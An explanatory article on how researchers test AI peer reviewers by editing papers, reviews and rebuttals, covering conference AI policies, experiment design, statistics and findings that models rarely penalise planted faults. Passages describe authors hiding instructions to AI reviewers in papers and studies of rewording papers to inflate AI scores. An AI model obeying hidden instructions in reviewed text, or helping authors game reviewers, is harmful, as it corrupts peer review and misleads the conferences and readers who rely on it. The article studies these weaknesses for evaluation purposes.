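# How Edits to Papers and Author Rebuttals Change the Judgments of AI Reviewers

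## AI reviewers and the idea of a perturbation test

In peer review, a journal or conference asks researchers to judge a paper before it decides whether to publish. An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system that runs on one, that reads a paper and returns a written review, scores, or both. To find out what such a reviewer responds to, an experimenter can deliberately edit one of its inputs, run the reviewer again and compare the two judgments. The edit is called a perturbation, and the procedure is called a perturbation test.

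Most of this research concerns artificial intelligence conferences, which are short of reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, one of the largest of these conferences, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. The conference recruited over 28,000 people to judge them.

### How conference review works

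The 2026 guidelines for CVPR, a computer vision conference, describe a typical review process. Authors submitted their papers in mid-November 2025, and an algorithm matched each paper with several reviewers, who had until 12 January to write their initial reviews. Authors saw the reviews on 22 January and had a week to send a written reply, called a rebuttal. The reviewers then discussed the paper with an area chair, usually a more senior researcher, and updated their ratings. The area chair weighed the paper, reviews and rebuttal, and drafted a meta-review recommending a decision. Final decisions went out on 20 February.

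A review combines written comments with scores. Several of the experiments on AI reviewers use the review form of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a reviewer gives 1 to 4 points each for soundness (how well the methods and results support the claims), presentation (how clearly the paper sets them out) and contribution (how much the work adds), and then an overall score of 1 to 10. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has an overall scale of 1 to 6 (NeurIPS, 2026), on which a single point can move a paper from borderline reject (3) to borderline accept (4).

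At NeurIPS, authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. They may report new results but may not submit a revised paper, and the original submission remains the basis for the recommendation. Under the handbook, area chairs should focus more on the comments than the scores and judge the quality of each review. Their job therefore includes discounting bad reviews, which averaging the scores would not do. An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers must give a justification as thorough as a full review.

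A language model can be used at almost any stage of this sequence. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists matching reviewers to papers, writing reviews, supporting meta-reviews and drafting rebuttals. Some uses are separate from the judgment itself. Before its 2026 deadline, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered authors feedback from a Google tool on about 4,500 papers, and no reviewer saw the feedback. According to what AAAI told its reviewers, a model at AAAI-26 summarised where the reviews agreed and differed, for senior committee members and area chairs only.

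Perturbation experiments mostly give the model one of two roles. As an AI reviewer, it receives only the paper $p$. As a meta-reviewer, it receives the paper, the reviews $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ and the rebuttal $b$, and returns an overall score and a decision. Many human reviewers also read the rebuttal and then revise their scores, but Li, Li and colleagues leave this step out of the reviewer's role to keep the experiment manageable.

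### How far language models have entered review

The best-known count comes from the public reviews for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on them and classified 15,899, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement. Emi's company sells the detector, so its error rates matter. In a control run on reviews from 2022, the detector labeled no human-written reviews as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence against false positives on unedited human text, but it does not show how the detector classifies a reviewer's own notes after a model has rewritten them, when "heavily edited" and "fully generated" are easiest to confuse.

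Emi also found that scores rose with the degree of AI involvement, and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the paper as well as write the review. That may be right, but it may also be that lenient or hurried reviewers use these tools more.

In the largest official deployment of AI reviewing, AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas and colleagues put the cost at under a dollar per paper and the running time at under a day, and most survey respondents who gave an opinion found the reviews useful. AAAI replaced no human reviewers and did not let the model make decisions or give numerical scores, which are what most perturbation tests measure.

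Other venues differ in what they allow individual reviewers to do. CVPR bans language models from every part of reviewing, on the grounds that comments must be the reviewer's own opinion and that online chatbots store what users paste into them.

ICML 2026's chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), wrote in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that some researchers saw an opportunity in language models and others "a grave danger to the future of academia". ICML's Policy A bans reviewers from using language models, while Policy B lets them use one to understand the paper and polish the review, but not to suggest strengths, weaknesses or questions for the authors. Authors can insist on Policy A. Area chairs may not use generative AI in any form. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because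 reviewers connected with those papers had broken rules they had agreed to.

ICLR was more permissive for 2026. Reviewers could use a model if they disclosed it, but they remained responsible for every sentence. A review written from scratch by a model could breach the conference's code of ethics. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires anyone who uses a model to submit an original assessment in their own words. NeurIPS 2026 allows reviewers to use only the model it supplies, and only on papers in an experiment. The experiment randomly assigns consenting reviewers, paper by paper, to no assistance, open-ended assistance or more structured assistance. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which type of assistance, if any, the reviewer had.

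### Why agreement with human reviewers is a weak test

An obvious way to evaluate an AI reviewer is to compare its scores with human ones. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) did this for ICLR 2026 in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores, compared with 0.49 between one AI reviewer and another. The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, while human reviewers averaged 4.3.

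A correlation of 0.15 with human scores is a warning sign, even though those scores are too noisy for anyone to expect a figure near 1. Baumann and colleagues point to the NeurIPS 2021 consistency experiment, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers and the outcome depended heavily on who the reviewers were. Suppose that half the variance in human scores reflects a paper's merit and the other half reflects chance. A reviewer with perfect knowledge of merit would then correlate with those scores at $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. That much noise cannot explain 0.15, because a perfect reviewer would correlate that weakly only if merit accounted for about 2% of the variance.

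The final decision is also an imperfect yardstick. Across 8,015 ICLR papers with both human and AI reviews, Baumann and colleagues found that average human scores predicted acceptance better than average AI scores did (0.822 against 0.710, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Area chairs made those decisions after reading the reviews, so the comparison measures a review's influence as well as its accuracy.

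High agreement with human reviewers would not show what the model responds to. Careful researchers tend to write careful prose, so a model that scored only fluency would agree with human reviewers to some extent over an ordinary batch of papers, but it would also approve a fluent paper with a broken experiment. Correlations across papers cannot expose this problem, because any two papers differ in topic, length, quality of evidence and many other ways at once.

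A perturbation test edits one thing in a paper and keeps the rest fixed, so if the score changes consistently, the edit is the cause. The experimenter does not need to know the paper's true merit, which nobody can measure, and only has to defend the much weaker claim that the edited version is worse than the original, or no worse. However, the test only shows how a reviewer responds to the kinds of edits tested. A model could detect every missing control group in a set of edited papers and still be very bad at telling important papers from dull ones.

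### Two expectations

Perturbation tests rest on two expectations: faults should lower scores, and neutral edits should not move them.

In a directional test, an experimenter makes an edit that should raise or lower the reviewer's score, then checks whether the score moves that way. For example, an invented paper might describe a program that recognises skin diseases in photographs, and state that the researchers measured its accuracy on patients whose pictures they had not used in training. The experimenter changes this sentence to say that they measured accuracy on the training pictures. The main result no longer supports the claim that the program works on new patients, so the soundness score should fall.

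An invariance test checks that the score stays the same after an edit that changes neither the evidence nor the clarity. In the same paper, for example, "We collected 4,000 photographs from three hospitals" could become "Our data consist of 4,000 photographs, which we collected from three hospitals". If the score rises or falls with this edit, it depends on something other than the science. A model's score can also vary when the paper has not changed, so either test needs repeated measurements and a statistical criterion.

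Neither test is very useful alone, because a model that gives every paper a 6 passes every invariance test, and a model that marks down any edited text passes every directional one. If the review form has several scores, a single edit can serve for both tests. Li, Li and colleagues expect removing methodological detail to lower the soundness score but not the scores for other qualities, so a drop in one of those also counts as an error.

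"Neutral" is the harder word to pin down. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, define it through human judgment. If $V(x)$ is the merit that a consensus of responsible experts would assign to a paper $x$, an edited version $x'$ is acceptable when

$$|V(x') - V(x)| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for the ordinary noise in human review. The definition permits some change of meaning, as long as experts would not value the paper differently. It also turns neutrality into a factual claim that somebody ought to check. Clear writing is a legitimate criterion on every form described above, and a thorough rewrite may make a paper clearer. If the presentation score then goes up, the AI reviewer may have done its job. A rise in soundness with the same experiments and the same results is much harder to excuse.

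### From text metrics to whole papers

Perturbation tests are older than AI reviewers. Researchers who build translation or summarisation systems rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that score machine-written text. They used to validate these metrics mainly by how well the scores correlated with human ratings of overall quality. Sai and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, argued that this was inadequate. They wrote templates that damage a text in only one respect, for example by dropping information it should cover, and checked whether the metric's score fell. Existing metrics failed even on simple edits.

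Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, used planted errors to test a language model as a paper reviewer. They wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with a deliberate error, and the model found the error in seven. The study was small, and errors are easier to find in short papers written for the purpose than in full-length papers.

Later work used real, full-length papers. Li, Li and colleagues took 508 papers accepted by ICLR in 2024, with their reviews and rebuttals, and used a language model to produce 79,302 edits. Each edit changed only the paper, the reviews or the rebuttal. They chose accepted papers because these are more likely to be sound before editing, which makes it easier to attribute a flaw to the edit.

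AAAI's organisers used the same idea before they launched their pilot. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), they tested the system on papers crafted to see whether it could find mathematical or logical errors, and ran it repeatedly on identical inputs to check its consistency. Biswas and colleagues then built a benchmark of 783 edited papers from the previous year's conference, with faults in the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness or significance. Their system gives no scores, so they checked whether the written review identified the planted fault. This differs from measuring a score shift, because a model can describe a serious flaw in its comments and still recommend acceptance.

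### Edits to content and hidden instructions

Some authors have hidden instructions to an AI reviewer in their papers, a practice that ICLR and NeurIPS both ban. An edit to content instead changes sentences that every reader sees, so a human expert can compare the two versions and decide whether the science has changed. A model that follows a hidden instruction has failed to separate the text under review from its own instructions. But if its score rises because the abstract was reworded, the flaw is in how it judges papers, and filtering out every hidden instruction would not fix it.

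Conference organisers can also search documents for hidden text and punish the authors, but rewording, as Li, Zhang and colleagues note, may look just like ordinary scientific editing. Baumann and colleagues add that authors can openly have a model rewrite a whole paper without breaking any current conference policy. NeurIPS calls tuning a paper's text to suit a language model a "gray zone". It tells reviewers who are allowed to use its model to watch for such tuning, partly for the sake of authors "who wrote their papers for people and not for machines".

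## How a perturbation test is built and analysed

A perturbation test has five steps: choose papers, edit them, check the edits, run the AI reviewer on both versions, and compare the results. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, write $f(x)$ for the score that a reviewer gives to paper $x$, and $g(x)$ for the edited paper. The score shift is then

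$$\Delta(x) = f(g(x)) - f(x).$$

A paper that scores 6 before the edit and 5 after it has a shift of −1. Chance, a side effect of the rewriting, or the way the experimenter picked the papers can also cause a shift, and much of the design work goes into ruling these out.

### Choosing the papers

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) plants faults in accepted papers, which are more likely to be sound to begin with, as Li, Li and colleagues also do. Dycke and Gurevych started with about 13,000 papers from four conferences on AI and language processing and kept the 3,532 whose text and tables converted cleanly into a format that a model could edit. From these they sampled 18 papers for developing prompts and 138 for the test. They dropped five of the 138 because they reported no empirical findings, which left 133.

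A test of whether authors can raise a score needs papers whose scores have room to rise. Li, Zhang and colleagues take their main results from 80 rejected conference submissions because authors whose papers were rejected have the most to gain. Findings from one kind of paper may not carry over to another, and Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge that borderline or rejected papers might have responded differently to their edits.

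Another drawback of published papers is that the model may have seen them, or their reviews, during training. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 that were still under review. To test whether a paper's score depends on what its authors say about their use of AI, it replaces only that statement.

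### Making the edit

Because Li, Li and colleagues change only the paper, the reviews or the rebuttal in each test, they know which document moved the score. They make three kinds of edit to each:

| Document | Target | What the edit does | Edits that passed a manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Contribution | Exaggerates novelty and removes citations to closely related work | 100% |
| Paper | Soundness | Removes or obscures details of the method, such as statistical tests | 99% |
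| Paper | Presentation | Adds typos, awkward phrasing and run-on sentences | 100% |
| Reviews | Tone | Makes the comments hostile or dismissive | 95% |
| Reviews | Factual correctness | Adds three false criticisms to each review | 91% |
| Reviews | Conclusion | Replaces a positive rating with "strong reject" | Not needed |
| Rebuttal | Tone | Makes the authors hostile or sarcastic | 100% |
| Rebuttal | Completeness | Replaces real answers with empty promises | 94% |
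| Rebuttal | Presentation | Adds typos and disorganised paragraphs | 100% |

GPT-4o wrote all the edits except the change of rating, which is a simple text replacement. An average paper received 54 separate changes to its presentation but only 11 to its soundness, so a larger shift in the AI reviewer's judgments after the typos would not prove that the reviewer gives more weight to spelling than to methods.

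When the meta-reviewer model receives an edited paper, the human reviews and the rebuttal still describe the original. They may praise an experiment that the edited paper no longer explains. The model then has to handle this contradiction as well as judge a worse paper.

Dycke and Gurevych focus on something narrower, which they call a paper's research logic. A method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the findings that the paper offers as its contribution. A finding is sound only if the conclusions under it are sound and jointly support it, and a conclusion depends on its results in the same way. Judging a method takes outside knowledge, but a reader can check the links from results to conclusions to findings from the paper alone. If a reviewer misses a break in these links, unfamiliarity with the literature does not explain the error.

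Their system uses a language model to extract the chain, along with the passages that state each part of it. The model then breaks one link in one of three ways:

- **Finding:** it turns a correlation into a cause, reverses the direction of a cause, or drops a condition. The invented skin disease program from the previous section might work on photographs taken in three hospitals, and the edited paper would claim that it works on photographs in general.
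- **Conclusion:** it adds a claim that no experiment supports. One real paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy on a mathematics test, and the edited version adds an even greater gain of 7%.
- **Result:** it weakens or negates a number on which a conclusion depends, for example by changing a score of 0.907 to 0.807.

The model then edits the relevant passages to reflect the change, so that the paper still reads smoothly. About 86% of these edits are in the running text and the rest are in tables and captions, because the system does not alter images.

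For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych also make four kinds of neutral edit. They switch sentences between active and passive voice, switch between American and British spelling, add minor language errors, and rearrange the layout. The full set has 391 versions with a broken link and 540 neutral versions. They test whether the broken links change the reviews more than the neutral edits do, a stricter test than whether the broken links change the reviews at all.

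### Checking the edit

Someone has to confirm that a planted fault is a fault. The pass rates in the table above come from a manual check of whether each text matched the intended manipulation, which is a weaker test than asking whether an expert would think less of the paper. For example, GPT-4o could delete a statistical test from the methods section as instructed, and the edit would pass this check even if a table caption still described the test.

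Dycke and Gurevych asked three postgraduate researchers to assess 92 edited versions of 10 papers. They judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91.3% were plausible, and 79.4% were minimal, meaning they changed no more than necessary. However, the raters often disagreed about whether an edit damaged soundness. Their agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which on a yes-or-no question means that two raters gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If one planted fault in ten is harmless, the average penalty shrinks by roughly a tenth, which alone could not hide a strong reaction. The disagreement is more worrying, because a reviewer that ignores a debatable fault may be right to do so.

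Edits to formulas are easier to verify in principle. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used a program to scan each paper's source for places to plant an error, then a language model to write the replacement and explain why it was wrong. After automated filtering, the researchers checked 40 errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. The doubtful cases were mostly changes to numbers and empirical claims.

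Neutral edits need the opposite check, that nothing important has changed. One of the two authors inspected ten neutral versions of each type for Dycke and Gurevych and found the meaning intact every time. Chen and colleagues, who reword abstracts, add two automatic limits. The edited abstract must score at least 0.85 for similarity to the original on BERTScore, a measure that compares numerical representations of the words in two texts. It must also remain fluent, which they measure by perplexity:

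$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that GPT-2, a language model, gives to each of the $n$ words or word fragments, given the ones before it. Perplexity is low when the text is predictable. The edited abstract's perplexity may be at most 1.2 times the original's.

These limits catch clumsy or off-topic rewriting, but adding "not" to the main result might barely change either number. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran a blind comparison with 21 valid respondents, all with master's or doctoral degrees. To catch careless answers, they included one pair of identical texts and one pair in which a result was reversed. Across six real pairs, respondents agreed in 88.9% of their responses that both abstracts had the same core content.

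Six pairs is a very small sample, and two versions of a paper with the same core content can still differ in merit. One of the six strategies tells the model to exaggerate the paper's novelty and impact. A careful reviewer could fairly give that abstract a lower score even though the experiments are identical, so the edit is not neutral.

### Running the reviewer, with controls

A model's scores vary partly because it normally chooses its words with some randomness. To account for this, Li, Zhang and colleagues collect eight reviews of each paper before the edit and eight after it, and Leysen and colleagues collect two reviews of every version. Chen and colleagues instead switch the randomness off, so that the same input always produces the same output.

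That makes the score repeatable but does not make it stable. Dycke and Gurevych set randomness to zero for most of their models and compared reviews of original papers with reviews of neutral versions. Of all the assertions in either review, only 39% to 57% appeared in both, depending on the model. A trivial edit can thus change much of what a model says in its review, and repeating the review of a single text will not show how much the score depends on its exact wording.

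A test of planted faults therefore needs a placebo, an edit that goes through the same process but leaves the content alone. It shows how much rewriting alone moves scores. Ideally, the same model would rewrite the same sections to the same extent and at the same length, with instructions to preserve the content. The effect of the fault is then the shift in score after the faulty edit minus the shift after the placebo. The neutral edits of Dycke and Gurevych serve this purpose imperfectly. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise compare a treatment with a control when they test, for example, the effect of strongly worded claims on the score.

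A positive control checks whether the experiment can detect a reaction when there is one. Without it, unchanged scores after a planted fault could mean that the reviewer missed the fault or that the experiment cannot detect a reaction. Dycke and Gurevych use a simulated ideal reviewer, which they call the Oracle. It paraphrases a model's review of the original paper for each edited version. When the version has a broken link, the Oracle also adds a comment about the fault and lowers the score. The analysis detected this reaction in all three of its measures: the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score.

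So the analysis can detect a reviewer that reacts as it should. But the Oracle is much steadier than any real reviewer because it paraphrases the same review each time, and 96% of its assertions stay the same when the edit is neutral. This makes even a mild reaction easy to detect. A more demanding control would add the same comment and penalty to a fresh, noisy review each time.

Leysen and colleagues use a statement that AI did all the research and wrote the whole paper as a positive control that works on real reviewers. They expected any model that reads this statement to react to it. If a model did not, its lack of reaction to milder statements would mean little.

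The experimenter must also decide what counts as a reaction. *ProReviewer* (2026) reuses 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's papers but asks a second language model whether any weakness in the review identifies the planted error. About 12% of the detections this second model reports are false. Dycke and Gurevych prefer to measure the average change across many reviews, because a review cannot mention everything and may reasonably leave out a flaw in the logic to discuss a lack of novelty.

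### Testing whether the score has moved

Li, Zhang and colleagues give an illustration of how eight ratings of one paper might change after a rewording:

- before: 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 3 (mean 3.875)
- after: 5, 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5, 5 (mean 5.125)

The mean shifts by 1.25. To see whether chance could explain the shift, they use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two separate groups of measurements. The test ranks all 16 ratings from lowest to highest, and tied ratings share the average of their ranks. The two 3s get rank 1.5 each, the five 4s get 5, the eight 5s get 11.5, and the 6 gets 16. The ranks of the "after" ratings add up to $7 \times 11.5 + 16 = 96.5$, and those of the "before" ratings add up to 39.5.

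If the rewording had no effect, all 12,870 ways of dividing the 16 ratings into two groups of eight would be equally likely. The highest possible rank sum is 96.5, which requires the 6 and seven of the eight 5s, and only eight divisions achieve it. The probability of a result this extreme is 8/12,870, or about 0.0006, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test is one-sided because it only measures evidence for a rise.

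Eight reviews of one paper show how the model treats that paper, so they can't be counted as reviews of eight different papers. To find out whether an edit moves scores in general, the experimenter needs one score shift from each of several papers and a test for paired data. Leysen and colleagues average the two reviews of each version, subtract one average from the other to get the paper's shift, and apply a paired $t$-test, which divides the mean shift by its standard error.

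Li, Li and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works with ranks instead. It drops the papers whose scores did not change, ranks the remaining shifts by size while ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks separately for rises and falls. Suppose that six papers have shifts of −3, −2, −1, −1, +1 and 0. The three shifts of one point share rank 2, the shift of two points gets rank 4, and the shift of three points gets rank 5. The falls add up to 13 and the rises to 2. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, 4 of the 32 possible patterns of signs would favour falls at least this strongly, so $p = 0.125$ and the evidence is weak. With $N$ changed scores and a rank sum of $W$ in the expected direction, larger samples can use the approximation

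$$z = \frac{W - N(N+1)/4}{\sqrt{N(N+1)(2N+1)/24}}.$$

Because the test drops unchanged scores, it can give a significant result for a tiny effect. For example, if 490 of 508 papers keep their score, 15 lose a point and 3 gain one, the one-sided $p$-value is about 0.004, but the average shift is only −0.02.

Dycke and Gurevych cannot use a simple paired test, because they have about seven edited versions of each paper. All seven shifts subtract the same original review. If that review happened to be generous, all seven shifts will be too low, and treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. A mixed-effects model allows for this. In its simplest form, the shift for version $j$ of paper $i$ is

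$$\Delta_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F_{ij} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the version has a broken link and 0 if the edit is neutral. The term $u_i$ (the random effect) captures whatever the versions of one paper have in common, such as a generous first review, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining noise. The average shift after a neutral edit is $\beta_0$, so $\beta_1$ measures how much further the score moves when the edit breaks the logic. The test asks whether $\beta_1$ differs from zero.

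Most studies run many such tests, and at a threshold of 0.05 about one in twenty will look significant even when there is no real effect. Leysen and colleagues apply Holm's correction, which keeps the chance of any false positive across the whole set of tests at or below 5%. Dycke and Gurevych use the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. In their study, a $p$-value of 0.011 for the share of positive statements in one model's reviews rose to 0.068 after correction.

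### Testing whether a shift is small enough to ignore

A non-significant result does not prove that the edit had no effect. Dycke and Gurevych had 391 broken-link versions and 540 neutral ones. A rough calculation that ignores the grouping by paper suggests that they would usually detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation but could easily miss a smaller one. An invariance test therefore needs a method that can give positive evidence that any shift is negligible.

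Li, Li and colleagues use two one-sided tests, or TOST. The experimenter first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest average shift that would not matter. One test then asks whether the mean shift $\bar{\Delta}$ is reliably above $-\delta$, and the other asks whether it is reliably below $+\delta$:

$$t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{\bar{\Delta} + \delta}{SE}, \qquad t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\bar{\Delta} - \delta}{SE}.$$

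The standard error $SE$ is the standard deviation of the shifts divided by the square root of the number of papers. If $t_{\text{lower}}$ is high enough and $t_{\text{upper}}$ is low enough, the experimenter calls the two sets of scores equivalent.

Suppose an edit raises the scores of 100 papers by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. An ordinary $t$-test gives $0.4/0.1 = 4$, so the rise is highly significant. With an equivalence margin of ±1.0, $t_{\text{lower}} = 14$ and $t_{\text{upper}} = -6$. Both are well past the critical value of about 1.66 in magnitude, so the scores are also equivalent within that margin.

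The two results are compatible because the shift is reliably above zero and reliably below one point. The equivalence margin determines which result matters. With a margin of ±0.5 points, $t_{\text{upper}}$ is −1, so the equivalence claim fails.

Li, Li and colleagues set the equivalence margin at ±1.0 for the 10-point overall score and ±0.5 for the 4-point scores. These margins are generous. In the example, 54 of the 100 papers might gain one or two points while 26 lose one. Few authors would call that no change, yet the average gain would be below one point. Li, Li and colleagues would report this case as an increase, because they run the equivalence test only when the signed-rank test finds no difference. Even so, scores they report as "equivalent" may have moved considerably.

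A better margin would be based on the decisions that depend on the score. Leysen and colleagues simulate a conference in which one AI reviewer ranks all the papers and the top 27.4% are accepted, matching ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate. They take one accepted paper at a time, replace its review with a review of the edited version, and check whether the paper falls below the best rejected paper. They repeat this with a second review of the unedited version, because some accepted papers would fail on a second reading anyway. The difference between the two rejection rates is the effect of the edit on decisions.

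### Threats to validity

**The same model edits and judges.** In their main experiments, Li, Li and colleagues use GPT-4o both to write the edits and to score the results. They suggest that this probably explains why some edits that should have lowered the meta-reviewer's scores raised them, since language models tend to favour their own writing. Exaggerated claims, missing methods and typos in the paper all raised the scores by almost the same amount, which suggests that the scores responded to the rewriting itself. The experiments did not include a placebo rewrite by GPT-4o, which would have tested this directly.

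Dycke and Gurevych include neutral edits, but they used GPT-4o-mini to break the links and a smaller model, Phi-4, to make the neutral changes. If a reviewer scores one model's prose higher than the other's, that difference becomes part of the measured effect. Some of the neutral edits also add language errors, which might justify a slightly lower score and so narrow the gap between neutral and faulty versions. Using one model for both sets of edits, and a different one as the reviewer, would remove most of these doubts.

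**The text changes in length.** Removing methods makes a paper shorter, and adding false criticisms makes a review longer. If a model tends to reward length, the score will change for that reason alone. Length can also affect which parts of a paper the model receives. Dycke and Gurevych cut off the end of any paper that was too long for the model, so an addition near the start could push out part of the conclusion. Leysen and colleagues used only statements that fit in the space of the original, which kept the rest of each page in place. Their baseline statement, that the authors used no AI, is still much shorter than the others, but length does not seem to have mattered much, because the longer statement about help with grammar produced no significant shift.

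To test whether weak papers are easier to inflate than strong ones, researchers often group papers by their score before the edit. This can produce a false effect through regression to the mean. Suppose a reviewer would give every paper a 5 on average, but accidents of wording push each score to 4 or 6 with equal chance. A neutral rewrite changes the wording, so each paper again gets a 4 or 6 with equal chance, whatever it scored first. Both groups now average 5, which means that papers that first scored 4 gain one point on average and papers that first scored 6 lose one. The low group appears easy to inflate, although the edit doesn't raise scores on average.

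Chen and colleagues find this pattern in their data and argue that regression to the mean cannot explain it, because they had switched off the model's randomness. That removes the variation between repeated reviews of one text, but rewording the text can still shift its score by chance. Li, Zhang and colleagues also group papers by their original AI rating. They average eight reviews, which removes much of the random variation but none of the effect of the exact wording. It is safer to group papers by a measure that isn't used in the comparison, such as human scores or the model's scores for a separate set of neutral rewrites. Applying a placebo within each group would also show how much of the gain is an artefact. Even then, papers near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

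**The experimenter keeps the best of many tries.** If three rewordings have no effect, their average scores differ from the original's only by chance, yet at least one will beat the original three times in four. Testing for significance helps, but if a paper counts as a success when any of three rewordings passes at the 5% level, the chance of a false success can be as high as 15%. Li, Zhang and colleagues combine three strategies in this way for their headline figures. They also average the gain only over papers where the rewording succeeded. If 40 papers in 100 gain a point and the rest don't change, the average gain is 1.0 among the successes but 0.4 across all papers.

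An adaptive test deliberately picks the best of many tries, because a determined author could do the same. Its result estimates what such an author could achieve, not the average effect of rewording. The winning version also needs a fresh test, since the scores used to select it are probably too high. Li, Zhang and colleagues use six reviews to choose among candidates during the search and a sample of eight to evaluate the outcome. Chen and colleagues run their reviewer with the randomness off, so it would give the winning abstract the same score again. To get a fresh score, they would have to use another model or a different prompt.

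## Whether AI reviewers penalise planted faults

Three controlled experiments have tested whether AI reviewers that see only the paper lower their scores when it contains a planted fault. In all three, the score fell slightly or not at all. Results for the written reviews were mixed. In one experiment, reviews of papers with broken reasoning were no more critical than reviews of papers with altered spelling or layout. In another, which used much newer models, over nine in ten reviews quoted a planted wrong number.

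### Exaggerated claims, missing methods and typos

Li, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o review their 508 ICLR papers before and after each of the three kinds of edit. On the ten-point overall scale, exaggerating the paper's novelty lowered the average score by 0.04, removing details of the method by 0.07, and adding typos and clumsy sentences by 0.04. A fall of 0.07 is equivalent to seven papers in a hundred losing one point each. None of these falls was statistically significant. The equivalence margin was generous, but shifts this small would probably pass the equivalence test with a much narrower one.

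The scores for individual qualities moved even less, by at most 0.03 on their four-point scales. Removing methods left the average soundness score unchanged to two decimal places but lowered the presentation score, which was the only significant result in twelve tests.

The experiment has no positive control, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o's scores would have fallen after a worse fault. Some of the edits are also hard to catch or easy to forgive. The exaggerated versions leave out citations to closely related work, an omission that only a reviewer who knows the literature can notice. An accepted paper that loses about 11 details of its method may still explain most of what the researchers did.

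### Broken reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych ran twelve AI reviewers on their 133 papers and the 931 edited versions, each with either a broken link in the research logic or a neutral edit. Nine were general-purpose models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, with either a short review prompt or a longer one that included the conference's guidelines. Of the other three, TreeReviewer divides the work among several specialised agents, while Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer had extra training on peer reviews.

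The broken links did not change any of the twelve AI reviewers' number of comments about soundness, share of positive statements or score significantly more than the neutral edits did. Only the Oracle, the simulated ideal reviewer, showed a difference.

To compare the reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych calculate

$$z = \frac{|\bar{\Delta}_{\text{broken}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{neutral}}|}{\sigma_{\text{neutral}}}$$

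for each measure and average the three values. Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change from the review of the original paper, and $\sigma_{\text{neutral}}$ is the standard deviation of the changes after neutral edits. The Oracle scores 1.702. The real reviewers range from 0.018 to 0.126, with GPT-4.1 at 0.078.

Even these low values overstate the reaction. The formula measures the size of the difference but not its direction, so a reviewer unaffected by broken reasoning would still get a positive value by chance. With 391 broken and 540 neutral versions, that value would average about 0.05, by a rough calculation that treats every version as independent. The twelve reviewers average 0.057. Their ranking is therefore probably mostly noise, which would also explain why Reviewer2 came first although it runs on Llama 2, the oldest model in the test.

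### Wrong numbers in recent papers

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, repeated this kind of test with recent models. They took 60 papers on machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics that had appeared since 1 September 2026, too late for the models to have seen them in training. Each paper had at least five numbers in its running text that reported a measured result and also appeared elsewhere in the paper. Nguyen and Bagci made four edited versions of each paper:

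- one of these numbers is wrong
- five are wrong
- the same five are missing from their sentences
- the whole experiments section and every table are missing

Most of the wrong numbers were off by 2 to 4 points. In the invented skin disease paper, for example, the text might give an accuracy of 84% while a table still gives 81%. Three Claude models, from the small Haiku 5.5 to the large Opus 5.5, reviewed all the versions and scored each paper from 0 to 100, where 50 is a typical submission and 75 a likely acceptance.

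| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score, one wrong number | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Fall in score, five wrong numbers | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Fall in score, five missing numbers | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Fall in score, no experiments or tables | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Average gap between two reviews of the unedited paper | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Reviews that quote the one wrong number | 57% | 62% | 72% |
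| Reviews that quote at least one of five wrong numbers | 93% | 92% | 98% |

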